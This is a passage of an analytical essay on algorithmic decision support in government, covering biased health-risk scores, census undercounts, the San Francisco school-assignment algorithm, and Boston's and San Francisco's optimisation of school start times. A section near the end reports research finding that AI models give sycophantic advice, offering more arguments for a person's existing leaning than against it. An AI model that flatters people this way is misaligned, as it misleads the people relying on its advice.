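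That simulation measures the size of the bias, but a real algorithm could not remove all of it. For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The top-scoring group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost target and 12.1% under the conditions target, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money would have some reason to prefer the cost target. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but this made little difference. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been selected at random.

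Even the better target may understate the gap, because a chronic condition gets into the records only after a doctor has found it, and Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits.

The hospital was choosing among patients for one programme, whereas a government usually compares programmes or places. In both settings, an accurate prediction of the wrong quantity can disadvantage a group that the software never identifies, and past spending is a tempting measure of need in most public services. Ranking the invented town's quarters by past flood claims would make the mill quarter look safer than it is if many of its residents have no insurance. The test that Obermeyer and colleagues used would be harder to apply here. They could compare thousands of patients' scores with blood tests, but a council with two quarters has only two cases, and somebody would have to inspect the buildings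 for damp.

### People missing from the data

The New York models also relied on very few measurements from the districts that lost fire companies. According to Wallace and Wallace, the analysts timed 2,000 journeys by 15 vehicles, eleven based in Lower Manhattan, two in Brooklyn and two in Queens. None was based in the Bronx, and none was a fire engine. This may not have distorted the travel times much, because the team found that local traffic had only a minor effect on speed, and analysts later confirmed the travel-time formula in other cities. But the analysts could not learn how long it takes to fight a fire in a South Bronx tenement by timing a ladder truck's journeys in Lower Manhattan.

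Official statistics miss people too. The Census Bureau estimates that the 2020 US census had a net undercount of about 5% for Hispanic residents and 3.3% for Black residents, and a net overcount of about 1.6% for non-Hispanic white residents. If a flood plan is scored by the number of people protected per dollar, a 5% undercount in a district lowers its score by 5%, which could change the ranking only if the scores are close. Surveys can leave larger gaps when few people in some groups respond, and uneven response was a problem when Boston planned its school hours.

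Simulating the public with a language model may not solve this problem. A model will answer as a member of any group, including groups that rarely fill in surveys, but people who write little online appear in its training text largely as others describe them. A short biography in the prompt can also add the researcher's own stereotype, as when a simulated entrepreneur was told to regard higher taxes as a punishment for success.

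An accurate total can hide the resulting errors. Suppose a model predicts that 50% of residents in every group in a town support closing a riverside road. The actual figures are 54% of the majority and 14% of a minority that makes up a tenth of the town and uses the road to get to work. Overall support is exactly 50%, so the model's total is correct, but its estimate for the people with the most to lose is 36 points too high. Developers can find these errors by comparing simulated and real answers group by group. The comparison is least reliable for groups with few real answers, which are the groups that a simulated public was supposed to add.

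### Families who do not behave as the model assumes

San Francisco's school assignment system had data on every applicant but was still wrong about many of them. The school district introduced the system in 2011 to reduce segregation, give families equal access to good schools and make the process transparent. Parents could rank as many schools as they liked. The algorithm is a variant of *top trading cycles*, in which each child points to their favourite school that still has places, and each school points to the child with the highest priority. Wherever the pointers form a closed loop, every child in it gets the school they are pointing to, and the process repeats with the remaining children. Economists have proved that no family can do better by misreporting its preferences.

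In 2018 the school board voted to replace the system. By then, schools had become more segregated and parents were frustrated. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017 to find out why. They identified a series of assumptions that did not hold:

| Assumption | What the researchers found |
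|---|---|
| Families know which schools they prefer | There were 72 programmes, and one parent said that touring schools was "like a full time job" |
| Families rank schools honestly, because tactics do not pay | Parents exchanged tactics, and some received contradictory advice |
| Every family can use every school | A parent without a car could not take a child with special needs up a steep hill each day |
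| Competition makes weak schools improve | Parents relied on reputation and stereotypes, and weak schools lacked the money to compete |

The algorithm was meant to satisfy families' preferences, and by that standard disadvantaged families did very well. Children from the areas with the lowest test scores had the highest priority after siblings of current pupils, and 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. Yet in the schools they enrolled in, an average of 45% of pupils met the state's standard in English, compared with 57% in the schools other children enrolled in. The priority did help, since the average for their neighbourhood schools was 32%. But the algorithm could use only the preferences families submitted, and a parent who has no way of reaching a distant school will not rank it first. Preferences also differed by race and income, so satisfying them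 produced segregated schools.

In one of the study's best-known comparisons, families with the priority ranked 5.5 schools on average, while other families ranked 11.6. This difference is harder to interpret. The shorter lists may reflect a lack of time to research schools, or equally they may reflect confidence, because a family that is almost certain to get its first choice has little reason to list many more.

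Robertson and colleagues also had trouble reaching the families they were most concerned about. They recruited parents through online groups and interviewed them in English. Of the 12 who gave their details, none was Black and only one described their income as low. The application data cover everyone, but the explanations come mostly from better-off parents, and interviews can reveal false assumptions only about the people who answer.

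The San Francisco algorithm assigned children to schools rather than advising human decision-makers, but decision-support simulators need the same kind of assumptions about behaviour. A flood model may assume that everyone who receives a warning leaves. If a tenth of the residents have no car, the model will overstate how many lives warnings save and make a wall look less necessary. The assignment model also treated the quality of each school as fixed. Some Black parents and education researchers wanted the district to put more resources into schools in poorer neighbourhoods, but the model could not represent that option because it only matched children to existing places.

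### Goods that people refuse to put on one scale

Better data can correct an undercount or a false assumption about cars, but some people object to scoring certain goods at all. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills, which are sacred to the Sioux. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, and the Sioux refused it because they wanted the land back. Entering a higher price in the model would not meet their objection, which is that no amount of money can replace the hills.

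Planners have sometimes denied that such goods exist. Roger Starr, who became New York's housing commissioner in the 1970s and proposed withdrawing services from declining districts, wrote that American communities could be "disassembled and reconstituted about as readily as freight trains", as long as residents had similar classes and incomes. On that view, an equally good flat elsewhere makes up for the loss of a neighbourhood, and relocation is easy to price because only the flat has to be replaced. But a parent in Robertson and colleagues' study said that children need to build relationships in their own community.

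Philosophers have a more precise argument that some goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that no single scale measures them both. Suppose the invented town can build a wall through an old burial ground, or save the burial ground and leave some homes at risk. A councillor has thought hard and cannot say that either plan is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, making the wall £1,000 cheaper would make it the better choice. But the councillor is still undecided at the lower price, so the plans are not equal. If neither is better, no pair of numbers can describe their values correctly. An economist can reply that the councillor is only unsure of the numbers and that £1,000 is too little to overcome the doubt, and the argument does not rule this out.

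The usual practical reply is that any decision trades one good against another anyway. If a route around the burial ground costs £2 million more, a council that takes it acts as if sparing the ground were worth at least £2 million, and a council that refuses acts as if it were worth less. Writing the number down would at least let residents argue about it and let the council treat similar cases alike.

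This reply is right that the council cannot avoid choosing, but a choice does not necessarily reveal a price. The council may have been keeping a promise to the families of the dead, and would perhaps have kept it even at £3 million, without thinking a different burial ground was worth as much. The £2 million is what the council gave up on this occasion. To use it as a weight in the next plan, an analyst would have to assume that the council was comparing amounts of one thing.

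A decision-support system can leave this dispute unsettled. Analysts can make the burial ground a constraint, which suits a town that has already decided to protect it but hides what the town gives up by doing so. Or they can search twice, once with the ground protected and once without, and show the council both sets of plans. The second approach becomes unwieldy if many groups each claim that something must not be traded away, since ten such claims would mean up to 1,024 searches. Some groups may also make these claims as a tactic to stop a project. Somebody then has to decide which claims the system will treat as absolute, and the families of the dead should have as much say in that decision as the engineers.

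## What happened when Boston and San Francisco used optimisation to set school hours?

Boston's school district asked residents about their goals before a computer worked out when each school should start. The city's school committee unanimously approved the resulting policy on 6 December 2017, and the superintendent withdrew the timetable on 22 December. In 2021 San Francisco changed the hours of its 133 schools with software that two of the same researchers had helped to design, and the new hours took effect. (The district's algorithm for assigning pupils to schools is a separate system.)

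### From bus routes to school hours

School hours are hard to change mainly because of buses. One bus can serve three schools if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so a district that staggers its start times needs fewer buses. Boston adopted three start times in 1990 and was supposed to rotate its schools among them every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74% of its high-school pupils started before 8:00. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends that they start no earlier than 8:30, because teenagers' body clocks keep them awake late.

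In spring 2017 the district held a contest, with $15,000 in prizes, for programs to route its buses and set its school hours. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won it and describe their method in *From School Buses to Start Times*. The routing part has four steps:

1. Assign each pupil to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
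2. Join the stops into bus trips, and prepare several alternative sets of trips for each school. Some sets need fewer buses and others have shorter rides.
3. Pick one set for every school so that as many buses as possible can go on to serve another school.
4. Link the chosen trips into a day's work for each bus.

The alternatives in step 2 matter because the cheapest routes for one school may use buses that another school needs. In tests on artificial districts, preparing two sets of trips per school instead of one reduced the number of buses by about 20%. For Boston, the method needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the district's hand-made routes. To be safe, the district removed only 50 buses in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

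Setting the hours is a much larger problem. With 125 schools and only three possible times for each, there are more than 10^59 timetables, and nobody could work out bus routes for all of them. Bertsimas and his co-authors therefore used a proxy for the cost of transport. For every pair of schools and every pair of start times, they calculated how easily a bus could serve one school and then the other. The whole problem is then:

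```
minimise   sum over objectives of
           weight × ( sum over pairs of schools of
                      cost of starting school S at time s and school T at time t )
```

Two schools that both start at 7:30 cannot share a bus, so they score worse on transport than a pair that starts an hour apart. The same formula can also handle objectives that depend on only one school's start time. For example, a high school with 800 pupils that starts at 7:30 might add 800 to the penalty for early starts.

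The program begins with a set of hours, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for those schools while keeping the others fixed, and repeats this until no such change helps. It then starts again from a different set. The method usually finds a very good timetable for the chosen weights, but it cannot prove that no better one exists. The researchers still labelled the scenario that Boston chose "Optimal", to distinguish it from the others they showed.

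### What the district asked for

The district began in autumn 2016 by inviting parents and staff to rate possible start times, at every quarter-hour from 7:00 to 9:30, on a scale from 1 to 7. It gave a parent's answers twice the weight of a staff member's. Most people preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but preferences varied widely, even within a single school. Computer calculations also showed that a slight rise in average satisfaction could require dozens of extra buses.

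The district therefore turned to broader goals that it thought residents shared. Its consultation produced four, which it wanted to achieve equitably: have more high-school pupils start after 8:00 a.m., send fewer elementary pupils home after 4:00 p.m., give priority to schools with many special-education pupils, and put the money saved on busing into classrooms.

The survey's serious gap was that schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates, and the researchers' method for handling small samples made those schools' answers count for less. They added three imaginary parents to every school, each with the citywide average opinion. Suppose the average parent in the city rates a 7:15 start 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all the parents who respond at two schools rate it 0 (the figures are invented). A school with 57 responses would score 0.02, while one with three would score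 0.2, making a 7:15 start look much less unpopular there. This is a standard way to stop a handful of answers from dominating, and the satisfaction score had only a small role in the final plan. But Bertsimas and colleagues concede that the low response left open the important question of whether families with different incomes wanted different hours for their younger children because of their work.

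The researchers tried tens of thousands of combinations of weights for the district. The timetable the district chose would have cut the share of high-school pupils starting before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. It would also have made up to $18 million available for classrooms.

A simplified example shows how a timetable could improve hours for both age groups and also save money. Suppose 100 buses each make three trips every morning: to high schools for 7:30, to some elementary schools for 8:30, and to other elementary schools for 9:30. If the high schools swap times with the 9:30 elementary schools, no high-school pupil starts before 8:00, no elementary pupil leaves late in the afternoon, and the district still needs 100 buses. Measured by the district's objectives, this is a large gain with no downside. But a third of the schools,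 all serving the youngest children, now start two hours earlier.

### Sixteen days in December

The committee approved the goals before it could see the new school hours. The morning after the vote, adamg (2017) wrote in *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later* that members of the MIT team had been due to work overnight to get the schedules ready. The district published the new hours that day, nine months before they were to begin.

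The timetable changed the hours of 84% of schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) described a three-year-old whose school would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. Some elementary schools would move from 9:30 to 7:15. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), a city councillor's office counted 17 elementary schools with shifts of two hours or more, and a petition against the changes collected nearly 9,000 signatures.

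About 200 opponents went to a committee meeting on 13 December, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". Two days later the superintendent, Tommy Chang, defended the policy in a letter but offered ten more meetings and possible adjustments. Brownsberger (2017), a state senator, reprinted the letter in *Boston School Hours*. A week after sending the letter, Chang abandoned the policy, explaining in *Read Boston superintendent’s letter* (2017) that the shifts had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

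Boston kept the new bus routes. K-12 Dive reports that the MIT team went on working with the district on transport.

### Rival explanations

In one account, the protests came from families who already had good hours. Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, describes signing a newspaper article against the plan and having second thoughts after he met the researchers. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, in a district where about 15% of pupils are white. The old timetable had favoured white families. WGBH (2017) reported that Chang told the meeting that only 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils.

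This probably explains some of the opposition. But a photograph of an evening meeting shows only the people who could attend, and parents who were at work or at home with children may have disliked the plan just as much. The Dorchester Reporter (2017) covered well-attended meetings across the city the following week, where people feared the changes would hurt some of the district's most vulnerable families. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, also opposed the timetable.

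The NAACP and its allies argued that the plan itself was unfair. Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* supported later hours for high schools but objected to elementary school days that ended at 1:15 or 1:55. Parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, and less likely to be able to afford childcare until they finished work. WGBH quoted a parent of five who already could not afford after-school programmes.

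The district replied that about 54% of pupils in each major racial group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00, the most popular hour, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), an essay by the law professor Ellen Goodman. Under the old timetable, white pupils had the largest share starting in that hour, at 39%. This looks incompatible with the civil-rights groups' figures, in which more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start before 8:00 or after 9:00. A parents' group wrote in QUEST's *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times* that every racial group would have fewer starts between 8:00 and 9:00 than before.

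Both sets of figures could be right, because Goodman's cover all pupils and the parents' group may have been describing only elementary pupils. If elementary pupils made up half of the total, and 33% of them and 75% of older pupils started in the popular hour, the overall figure would be 54%. In this way, the average can improve for every racial group while elementary pupils in every group do worse.

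Even a correct table of start times does not show how those times affect families. The researchers' formula can account for equity by penalising the squared gap between two groups' average costs. Suppose half of the pupils in a rich group and half in a poor group start at 7:15, and the analysts assign that start a cost of 1 for every pupil. Both groups then average 0.5, and the gap is zero. If the early finish is twice as hard on the poor group, its average rises to 1 while the rich group's stays at 0.5, so the same timetable is unequal. To decide whether the cost should be 1 or 2, the district needed information about work and income that its survey had not collected. The civil-rights groups therefore had a strong objection, although nobody has measured how much harder the new hours would have been for poorer families.

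As Chang's explanation suggests, the objectives also left out how far anyone's day would move, though they counted how many pupils would have undesirable hours. Bertsimas and colleagues list "limiting change" among the objectives their model can include. The Regulatory Review reports that district officials had considered it, but told the school committee that other goals had taken priority over "minimizing overall change in the system".

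Giving no weight to an objective, such as keeping school hours stable, can have large effects. Suppose that two elementary schools with 300 pupils each start at 7:30 and 9:30, and that exchanging their hours would save one bus. The number of pupils with each start time stays the same, so only the bus affects the score, and the computer makes the exchange. Boston's savings work out at roughly $100,000 a year per bus, or $167 for each of the 600 pupils whose day moves by two hours. Most parents would probably want more than that as compensation in the first year, though the saving recurs every year and families adapt. A penalty for change could rise with the square of the shift, so that moving one school by two hours would count as much as moving 16 schools of the same size by half an hour.

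A penalty on change is also biased, because it protects people who already have good hours. Goodman points out that in Boston more stability would have meant less equity. The district made this political choice before most families knew what was at stake.

Several observers think the process was the main problem. The district's consultation reached about 10,000 people and included 17 community meetings, but it asked about goals in the abstract and did not let families try the model. Goodman notes that the contest was entirely technical, so the winners had no reason to build a public version, or a tool that would show a neighbourhood how changing its school's hours would affect the rest of the system. The Boston Globe later published a simulation in which readers could change the priorities. Ito thinks the simulation would have been extremely useful from the start, and that people who understood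 the aims would have agreed that the new hours were better on the whole.

That is hard to test. Goodman acknowledges that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however well the district explained it, and a parent who could see why a child had to start at 7:15 might have been just as angry. A public model would at least have let people see the large changes in start times sooner. Those changes were probably the main cause of the failure, since Chang gave them as the reason and they upset both the white parents at the meeting and the civil-rights groups.

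### Did the community agree on an objective standard?

Bertsimas and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that an algorithm lets leaders base decisions on "an objective standard agreed upon by the community" rather than on the political whims of special interest groups.

This argument has some merit. The old hours had no such justification. They had survived since 1990 because nobody could work out an affordable alternative, and piecemeal changes tend to favour the schools with the most vocal and best-connected parents. Anyone could check a timetable against written criteria such as "after 8:00" and "before 4:00". One of the criteria, later hours for high schools, also had wide support. After the district postponed the plan, the civil-rights groups repeated their support for later high-school hours in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation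 of Bell Times*, though they wanted less disruption to after-school activities.

But people can agree on each goal without agreeing on what the goals require together. In an article in the Bay State Banner, parents and students working with the Boston Education Justice Alliance accepted that most parents at the district's meetings had supported later start times for high schools, but objected that nobody had asked parents about earlier start times for elementary schools. As the simplified district shows, other schools have to take the early bus trips that high schools give up, unless the city pays for more buses. An honest question would have been: "Should high schools start later if many elementary schools have to start at 7:15?"

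Residents had not agreed on the weights either. They had discussed goals, but district officials picked one scenario from the thousands that different weights produced. This standard is "objective" only in the sense that a computer can apply it consistently. Once people saw the result, the district postponed the plan, in the researchers' words, "to adjust the objective weights and constraints". A community that wants to change a standard as soon as it sees the consequences never really agreed on it, as one would expect from Edenhofer and Kowarsch's argument about revising goals.

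### A rougher model in San Francisco

In 2019 California passed a law barring middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools from starting before 8:30. San Francisco had to comply by autumn 2022. Its schools started at up to 18 different times, and in December 2020 its chief of operations asked Delarue for help. Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

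They decided to look for timetables that were "good enough", using a much simpler estimate of transport costs. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, the new program could produce a timetable in tens of seconds, while Boston's had taken 30 minutes. At 30 seconds each, someone could produce 960 timetables in an eight-hour day, compared with 16 at Boston's speed.

The loss of precision was probably small in comparison. Enrolment changes every year, so even an exact calculation of this year's bus costs would soon be out of date. The researchers had already written that a rough indication of cost was more than enough for choosing start times in Boston.

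In an earlier summary of the project, Lian lists its three parts: a fast algorithm, a method for generating many different timetables close to the best, and an interface for exploring them. The second part resembles the search for slightly more expensive energy plans in Bochum. The interface was a Google spreadsheet in which officials ticked boxes to add constraints and saw the best remaining options. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) adds that officials could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and existing routines.

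The researchers call this approach *interactive optimisation*. It is meant to help officials who know which timetables would be unworkable but rely on researchers unfamiliar with the district to solve the mathematical problem. If an official notices each conflict only after seeing a timetable, and each request to the researchers takes a week, dealing with 20 conflicts would take 20 weeks. Making the algorithm twice as fast would save a few minutes of each week, while a tool that the official can run alone would save nearly all of it. A simple mathematical model by Delarue and his co-authors also implies that reducing two teams' dependence on each other helps more than making either team faster.

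By April 2021 the district had chosen a timetable in which every school started at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools would finish at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The new hours began in August and saved the district over $5 million a year on transport.

Two of the researchers' accounts differ on who explored the options in San Francisco. The paper on the project describes policymakers using the tool. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, write that principals and parents used such tools as well, and that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded. Boston's officials had also seen many alternatives, although researchers ran the program for them. If only officials used the San Francisco spreadsheet, its success is weak evidence that access to the model would have won over Boston's parents.

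Drossman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could replace the spreadsheet. They reduced the problem to ten schools with 5,857 pupils, which still leaves 59,049 possible timetables. Language models simulated parents, principals and officials. Each simulated person had a hidden formula for scoring timetables and described their preferences in ordinary words to another model that could run the optimisation. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated person ended up with the best possible timetable 65% of the time. With only one exchange, the figure was 17%, even if the simulated person tried to explain everything at once.

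A chatbot designed for the task also did better than a general one, which sometimes made modelling errors that went unnoticed, though the gap was smaller with newer models. The results suggest that conversation helps an individual explain what they want. But each simulated person had fixed preferences and didn't have to reach agreement with anyone else, whereas Boston's parents wanted incompatible things.

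### What San Francisco's families thought

The researchers surveyed families and staff in 2022, a year after the change, and INFORMS reports that a majority of elementary-school families and staff approved. Their paper gives the size of the survey as about 27,000 and INFORMS gives it as nearly 28,000, but the number of responses was apparently much smaller. *Surprise?* (2023), a student project by Shrey Patel at Georgia Tech, analysed 6,304 responses, of which 531 left the satisfaction question blank. If 27,000 is the number invited, a little under a quarter replied.

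On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average was 3.26, slightly better than neutral. It differed between groups:

| Group | Average score | Gap from the overall 3.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 | +0.42 |
| Asian | 3.41 | +0.15 |
| More than one race | 3.25 | −0.01 |
| White | 3.24 | −0.02 |
| Filipino | 3.14 | −0.12 |
| Did not say | 3.11 | −0.15 |
| Black | 2.98 | −0.28 |
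| Native American or Alaskan | 2.90 | −0.36 |

Patel treated Hispanic background as a separate variable and gave no average for it. The table does not show how many people were in each group, so the highest and lowest averages may be based on few answers. Black respondents were close to neutral on average, and less satisfied than white or Asian respondents. Different start times do not seem to explain the whole gap, because among parents who got their first choice, Black parents were still less satisfied than others.

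Getting the preferred time made a much larger difference to parents' satisfaction than ethnicity did. Parents who got their first choice averaged 4.09, those who got their second 2.73, and those who got their third 1.84. If these three groups include everyone who answered, between about 39% and 63% of respondents got their first choice. The near-neutral overall average therefore combines many satisfied families with a good number of unhappy ones, much as Boston's survey of preferences would have suggested. Later starts were also associated with lower satisfaction, but all the parents at a school usually experience the same change, so its effect is hard to separate from that of other differences between schools.

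To check whether the sample was representative, Patel reweighted it to match the district's pupils, which changed average satisfaction by at most 0.04. The mix of groups therefore probably did not distort the result much, but reweighting cannot show whether the Black parents who answered felt the same as those who did not. Parents at schools with higher response rates were slightly less satisfied, so unhappy parents may have been more likely to reply. If so, the true average would be higher.

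The San Francisco results cannot be compared directly with Boston's, because Boston asked people in advance which hours they would like, while San Francisco asked how they felt after a year of the new hours, when some had already adapted. Nobody knows how Boston's parents would have answered in 2019 if the plan had gone ahead.

### Why the two cases are hard to compare

It is tempting to conclude that San Francisco succeeded because its officials could explore the options themselves. But several other things differed as well:

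| | Boston | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | the district's own goals | a state law with a deadline |
| Schools when the district chose the hours | open, with settled routines | preparing to reopen after teaching online |
| Notice given | nine months | about four months |
| Time to compute a timetable | 30 minutes | tens of seconds |
| Disruption to families | ranked below other goals | weighed against transport costs |
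| Yearly saving | up to $18 million (forecast) | over $5 million |
| Outcome | withdrawn 16 days after the vote | in effect from August 2021 |

The law may have been decisive. Boston's protesters could demand that the district keep its existing hours, and it did. San Francisco could not legally keep all its old hours, so opponents would have had to argue for a different new timetable, which is harder to organise around. The law did not require elementary schools to change, but changing high school hours affects other schools through the bus timetable.

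The pandemic also made change easier. Families had spent the 2020–21 school year at home, and many would have had to arrange transport and after-school care again even if school hours had stayed the same. Delarue called it "an opportunity to start with a clean slate". This could explain why four months' notice was enough in San Francisco when nine months seemed too short in Boston.

San Francisco may also have needed smaller shifts than Boston, where the district was swapping early schools with late ones. The ten schools that Drossman and colleagues used had been starting between 8:00 and 9:30, so each was within 25 minutes of one of the three permitted times. Bus constraints would have kept some schools from taking the nearest time, but many could have moved only a little.

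The researchers also changed several things at once. They gave officials a spreadsheet tool, included disruption among the concerns, settled for a smaller saving, and could draw on the experience of Boston. Any of these might have been enough on its own. There is more direct evidence that including disruption mattered than that the tool did, because Boston's objective had left out the complaint that Chang gave as his reason for withdrawing the plan.

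The Boston model can include a penalty on change, so researchers could still rerun it on the 2017 data with little effort, limiting the change in any school's start time to, say, 45 minutes. That would show how much of the $18 million, and how many of the later high-school starts, the city would have had to give up to spare families the longest shifts. The city would still have had to ask parents whether they preferred that timetable to the old one.

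## Do people still decide once a system has framed the options?

Boston's school committee voted for a policy, and the superintendent dropped the resulting timetable 16 days later, so people there kept the power to say no. But a council that can reject a plan may still have little say over what replaces it. The final human decision can have little effect on the outcome if the plan people would have chosen is missing from the list, if they lack the time or authority to depart from the system's recommendation, or if they defer to the computer.

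### A free vote on a short menu

The three flood plans from the invented town show how a missing option can change a result. Plan A is the cheapest, C protects the most homes, and B is the compromise. Suppose nine councillors rank them like this:

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If the analysts searched with a weighted sum, the council sees only A and C, and C wins by five votes to four. Yet B would have beaten A by five to four and C by six to three. The town spends £30 million more than most of its councillors wanted, although all of them voted freely and the figures for A and C were correct. Warning the councillors not to trust the computer would not have helped. They could have asked for another search, but they saw nothing on the screen to suggest that they needed one.

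Too many options cause a different problem, because somebody has to shorten the list before a committee can consider it properly. A committee that spent two hours on the 691 energy plans for the Bochum campus would have about ten seconds for each.

Officials who handle individual cases have less freedom than a council. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some American agencies require staff who overrule a risk score to justify the decision in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless decisions, but it makes accepting the score less work than overruling it.

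### A forecast that changed people's priorities

Deference is easier to study in individual cases than in policy choices, because hundreds of people can make the same decision with and without a computer's help. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an online experiment of this kind with 2,140 Americans. About half decided whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve weighing risk against other aims, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or helping people whom banks turn away.

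Some participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk, and others saw only a description of the person. The computer never recommended a decision. Three-quarters of the participants made decisions, and the rest predicted the risk. The researchers kept these jobs separate because asking people to predict risk could itself have made them more cautious. They then used the average prediction for each person as an estimate of the risk that the decision-makers perceived. The results for loans were:

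| | Without the computer's estimate | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Quality of predictions (from 0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of rejection at a perceived risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

The estimates made people's predictions more accurate and made applicants look much safer, but people did not approve more loans. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the estimates had changed people's predictions but not how they weighed risk. The rejection rate would have fallen to 14.9%. It was 23.2% when the simulation included both changes, so the change in how people weighed risk added 8.3 percentage points.

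This complicates Richard Jeffrey's proposal that experts should report a probability and let other people choose the threshold for acting on it. The computer reported a probability and left the threshold to people, but the threshold seems to have moved anyway. People may instead reject the riskiest fifth or so of the applications they see, whatever the estimates are. Lower estimates would then leave the number of rejections unchanged and make people look more cautious than they were. Either way, an agency that adopted the tool expecting to lend more would have been disappointed.

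The results for defendants were more mixed. Seeing the estimates made people less likely to detain someone with a perceived risk of 30% and more likely to detain someone with a perceived risk of 60%. In the simulations, this change lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them by 1.9 points.

Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the estimates said afterwards that risk should matter *less* in such decisions than the others did.

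The participants were not judges or loan officers, but Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. A risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one. That experiment could not show whether the score had changed the judges' priorities or only their estimates of risk.

A display of flood damage could plausibly affect a council in the same way, leading it to give the damage more weight than a park that is not on the screen. But a council usually debates a plan for weeks, with opponents in the room, whereas the participants made 30 decisions in about 20 minutes.

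### Following the computer and overruling it

People who review automated advice at work sometimes trust it too much and sometimes too little. Green reports that police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges, by contrast, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants. Training reduces *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to automated advice, but does not remove it.

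Some of the evidence is encouraging. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used a software glitch that had produced wrong risk scores to study staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. After the tool arrived, decisions moved closer to its assessments, but staff did not follow it equally in every case. Green acknowledges that an evaluation of one such tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overruled many of its errors. Call screeners may be unusually well placed to do this because callers give them information that the computer lacks. A councillor looking at a flood model seldom has such an independent source.

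### Advice from language models

Unlike a risk score, which is a single number, a language model can produce arguments. Its advice may also be *sycophantic*, matching what people seem to want to hear. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether such advice pushes people further towards what they already favour. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included how much to redistribute, whether to support a public policy and how to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI model, chatted with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

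The ordinary model was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had expected it to drive people apart. The extra-sycophantic model brought people together less, but did not drive them apart. This is probably because people learned something from the chats and allowed for the flattery. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary model made people somewhat more accurate.

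On questions of value, moving closer together is less clearly an improvement. Suppose one group of councillors wants to spend £30 million on flood defences and another wants £70 million. After consulting the same model, they might want £40 million and £60 million, or £60 million and £80 million. The gap halves in both cases, but in the second the model has also moved both groups towards spending more, which measuring only the gap would miss.

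Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of decision in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the donations of those who talked to a chatbot did not differ from those of the other groups. This may be compatible with the previous result, because the average would not change if generous people gave a little less and others a little more. It at least suggests that people can find an adviser convincing without doing what it recommends.

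*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tests language models' advice for politicians, but not what politicians do with it. The researchers gave the models real bills from the Romanian Senate and compared their output with the official explanations of those bills. Advice that resembles the official explanation would score well, though an opposition senator might want advice that opposes it.

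These tasks differ a good deal in how closely they resemble choosing a policy:

| Task | Who decided | Is it a policy choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing defendants and approving loans | Members of the public | No, these are individual cases under an existing policy |
| Screening calls about child abuse | Trained staff | No, for the same reason |
| Redistribution and support for public policies | Members of the public | The closest of these, but nobody had to answer to voters |
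| Donating to charity | Members of the public | No, it only shares the element of giving up money for others |

### Does it matter how a system presents the options?

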